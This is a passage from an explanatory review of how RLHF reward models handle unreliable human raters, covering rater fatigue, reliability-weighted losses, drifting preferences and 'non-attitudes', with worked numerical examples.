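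An analyst could adapt this method to changing reliability by treating each session as a separate worker, but the estimates would be imprecise. Suppose a rater judges fifty pairs in each of two sessions, the rewards of the two outputs in every pair differ by a known amount of 1, and her β falls from 1 in the first session to 0.5 in the second. The difference between the two estimates of β would be only slightly larger than its standard error.

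Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use several raters' answers to the same comparison. They estimate how often each rater answers "first reply", "second reply" or "tie" for each possible true preference. They use these rates to infer the most probable true preference in each comparison, and discard comparisons that are probably ties. They then multiply each remaining comparison's loss by a weight that rises with agreement among reliable raters. With five equally reliable raters, the weight is 0.51 if they split three to two and 0.88 if they all agree.

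They added the method to three training algorithms and tested it with two language models and two datasets. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose and four fell slightly. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant. In one comparison, the win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. It reached 45.4% without the loss weights but only 42.5% without the inferred preferences, so better labels seem to matter more than weighting. One dataset didn't identify raters, so the researchers used each answer's position in the list instead, which means a single "rater" in that dataset may be several people.

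Weighting the loss also has a different effect from putting β inside it. In the coding and medicine example, giving every medical judgement a quarter of the weight would slow learning about medicine but leave the best-fitting difference at 0.5, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Putting β = 0.5 inside the loss corrects the estimate to 1.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can monitor raters. In its model, a rater considers each pair of outputs carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. A company can compare the rater's answers with an expert's, but on three of the four datasets examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked answers per rater, because many of the pairs were close calls.

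They propose giving each rater some pairs twice instead. Her answers then agree with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ/2 is the chance that she changes her answer even when she considers the pair carefully. They expect δ to be small. But the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36, and repeated answers alone can't distinguish a careful rater with δ = 0.64 from a rater with δ = 0 who guesses on 64% of pairs. The model also assumes that η is constant, so a company that repeated the check every week might notice a change between weeks but not during a shift.

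Mou and colleagues' method does let reliability change over time. Their system uses a neural network that carries forward information from a human expert's earlier results to decide whether to classify a case itself or pass it to the expert. In tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real image labellers, it did better than systems that ignore time. But the network needs data on whether the expert was right, and a preference has no correct answer to check. For raters, only calibration questions could provide that feedback.

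### When preferences drift

Other methods allow the preferences themselves to change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) presents a non-stationary form of DPO, which outperformed ordinary DPO in a simulation with drifting preferences. The paper also tests the method with the language model Llama 2 and describes a simpler alternative, a sliding window that uses only recent judgements.

Favouring recent judgements makes sense when preferences drift, but it can make estimates worse when raters tire. Suppose a rater always values short replies 1 unit more than long ones, but her β falls from 2 in the first half of the record to 0.5 in the second. Under the standard assumption that β = 1, fitting the whole record gives a difference of 1.11. Fitting only the second half gives 0.5, because it discards her most reliable judgements.

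Now suppose she chooses at β = 1 throughout, but halfway through she comes to prefer long replies by 1. The estimate from the window correctly reflects her current preference, whereas the estimate from the whole record suggests she has none.

Timescale can help distinguish fatigue from a lasting change of taste. Fatigue should recur in each session and ease after a break, while a lasting change of taste should carry over to the next session.

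### Answers with no preference behind them

All these models assume that the rater has a preference to infer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the source of the repeated ratings discussed earlier, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters sometimes have none. One person in their data rated the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a "non-attitude", a term from public opinion research, and recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.

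They distinguish non-attitudes from "constructed" preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They recommend asking better questions when preferences are constructed, and fixing the task when a rating reflects a misunderstanding of it. They consider only genuine preferences fully suitable for training.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the obvious objection that richer noise models could account for all this, since a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each rater and each item can learn which answers to ignore. They accept that such models exist but respond that a single scale of noise hides the difference between an answer that contains no information and one whose information depends on how the question was framed.

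This response is convincing for constructed preferences. Suppose a rater prefers a neutral reply by 2 when she thinks about balance and prefers the alternative by 2 when she thinks about evasiveness, and she is equally likely to think about either. Her choices split evenly, so a model with one fixed reward fits them with β = 0. But if her β is 1, someone who knew which she was thinking about could predict her choice 88% of the time. To capture this, a model needs a reward that depends on her state or on the framing, as in the framework of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

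Ghafouri and colleagues recommend removing the influence of non-attitudes on the reward. Setting β = 0 for those answers does this, but it can't supply the missing preference. The model also has to identify which answers to ignore, and a single answer is too little evidence for that.

Their second response is that inconsistency shifts scores in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But on a scale with fixed ends, ordinary noise can also shift scores in one direction. Someone who answers at random averages 50, so carelessness alone would lower the average score of any prompt that careful people rate above 50.

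The evidence for how often non-attitudes occur is also limited. The 57% share reported earlier comes from 44 repeated ratings that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also used the content of the exchange to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes partly follows from the definition. They argue that inattention is not the full explanation because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. However, nine of the image labellers whose accuracy fell sharply in Mou and colleagues' data had also passed such checks.

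Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model. One easy step would be to let raters say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people could reply "I don't know". Tired raters might also choose "no preference" to save effort, so an analyst would still need to check whether they choose it more often as a session goes on.
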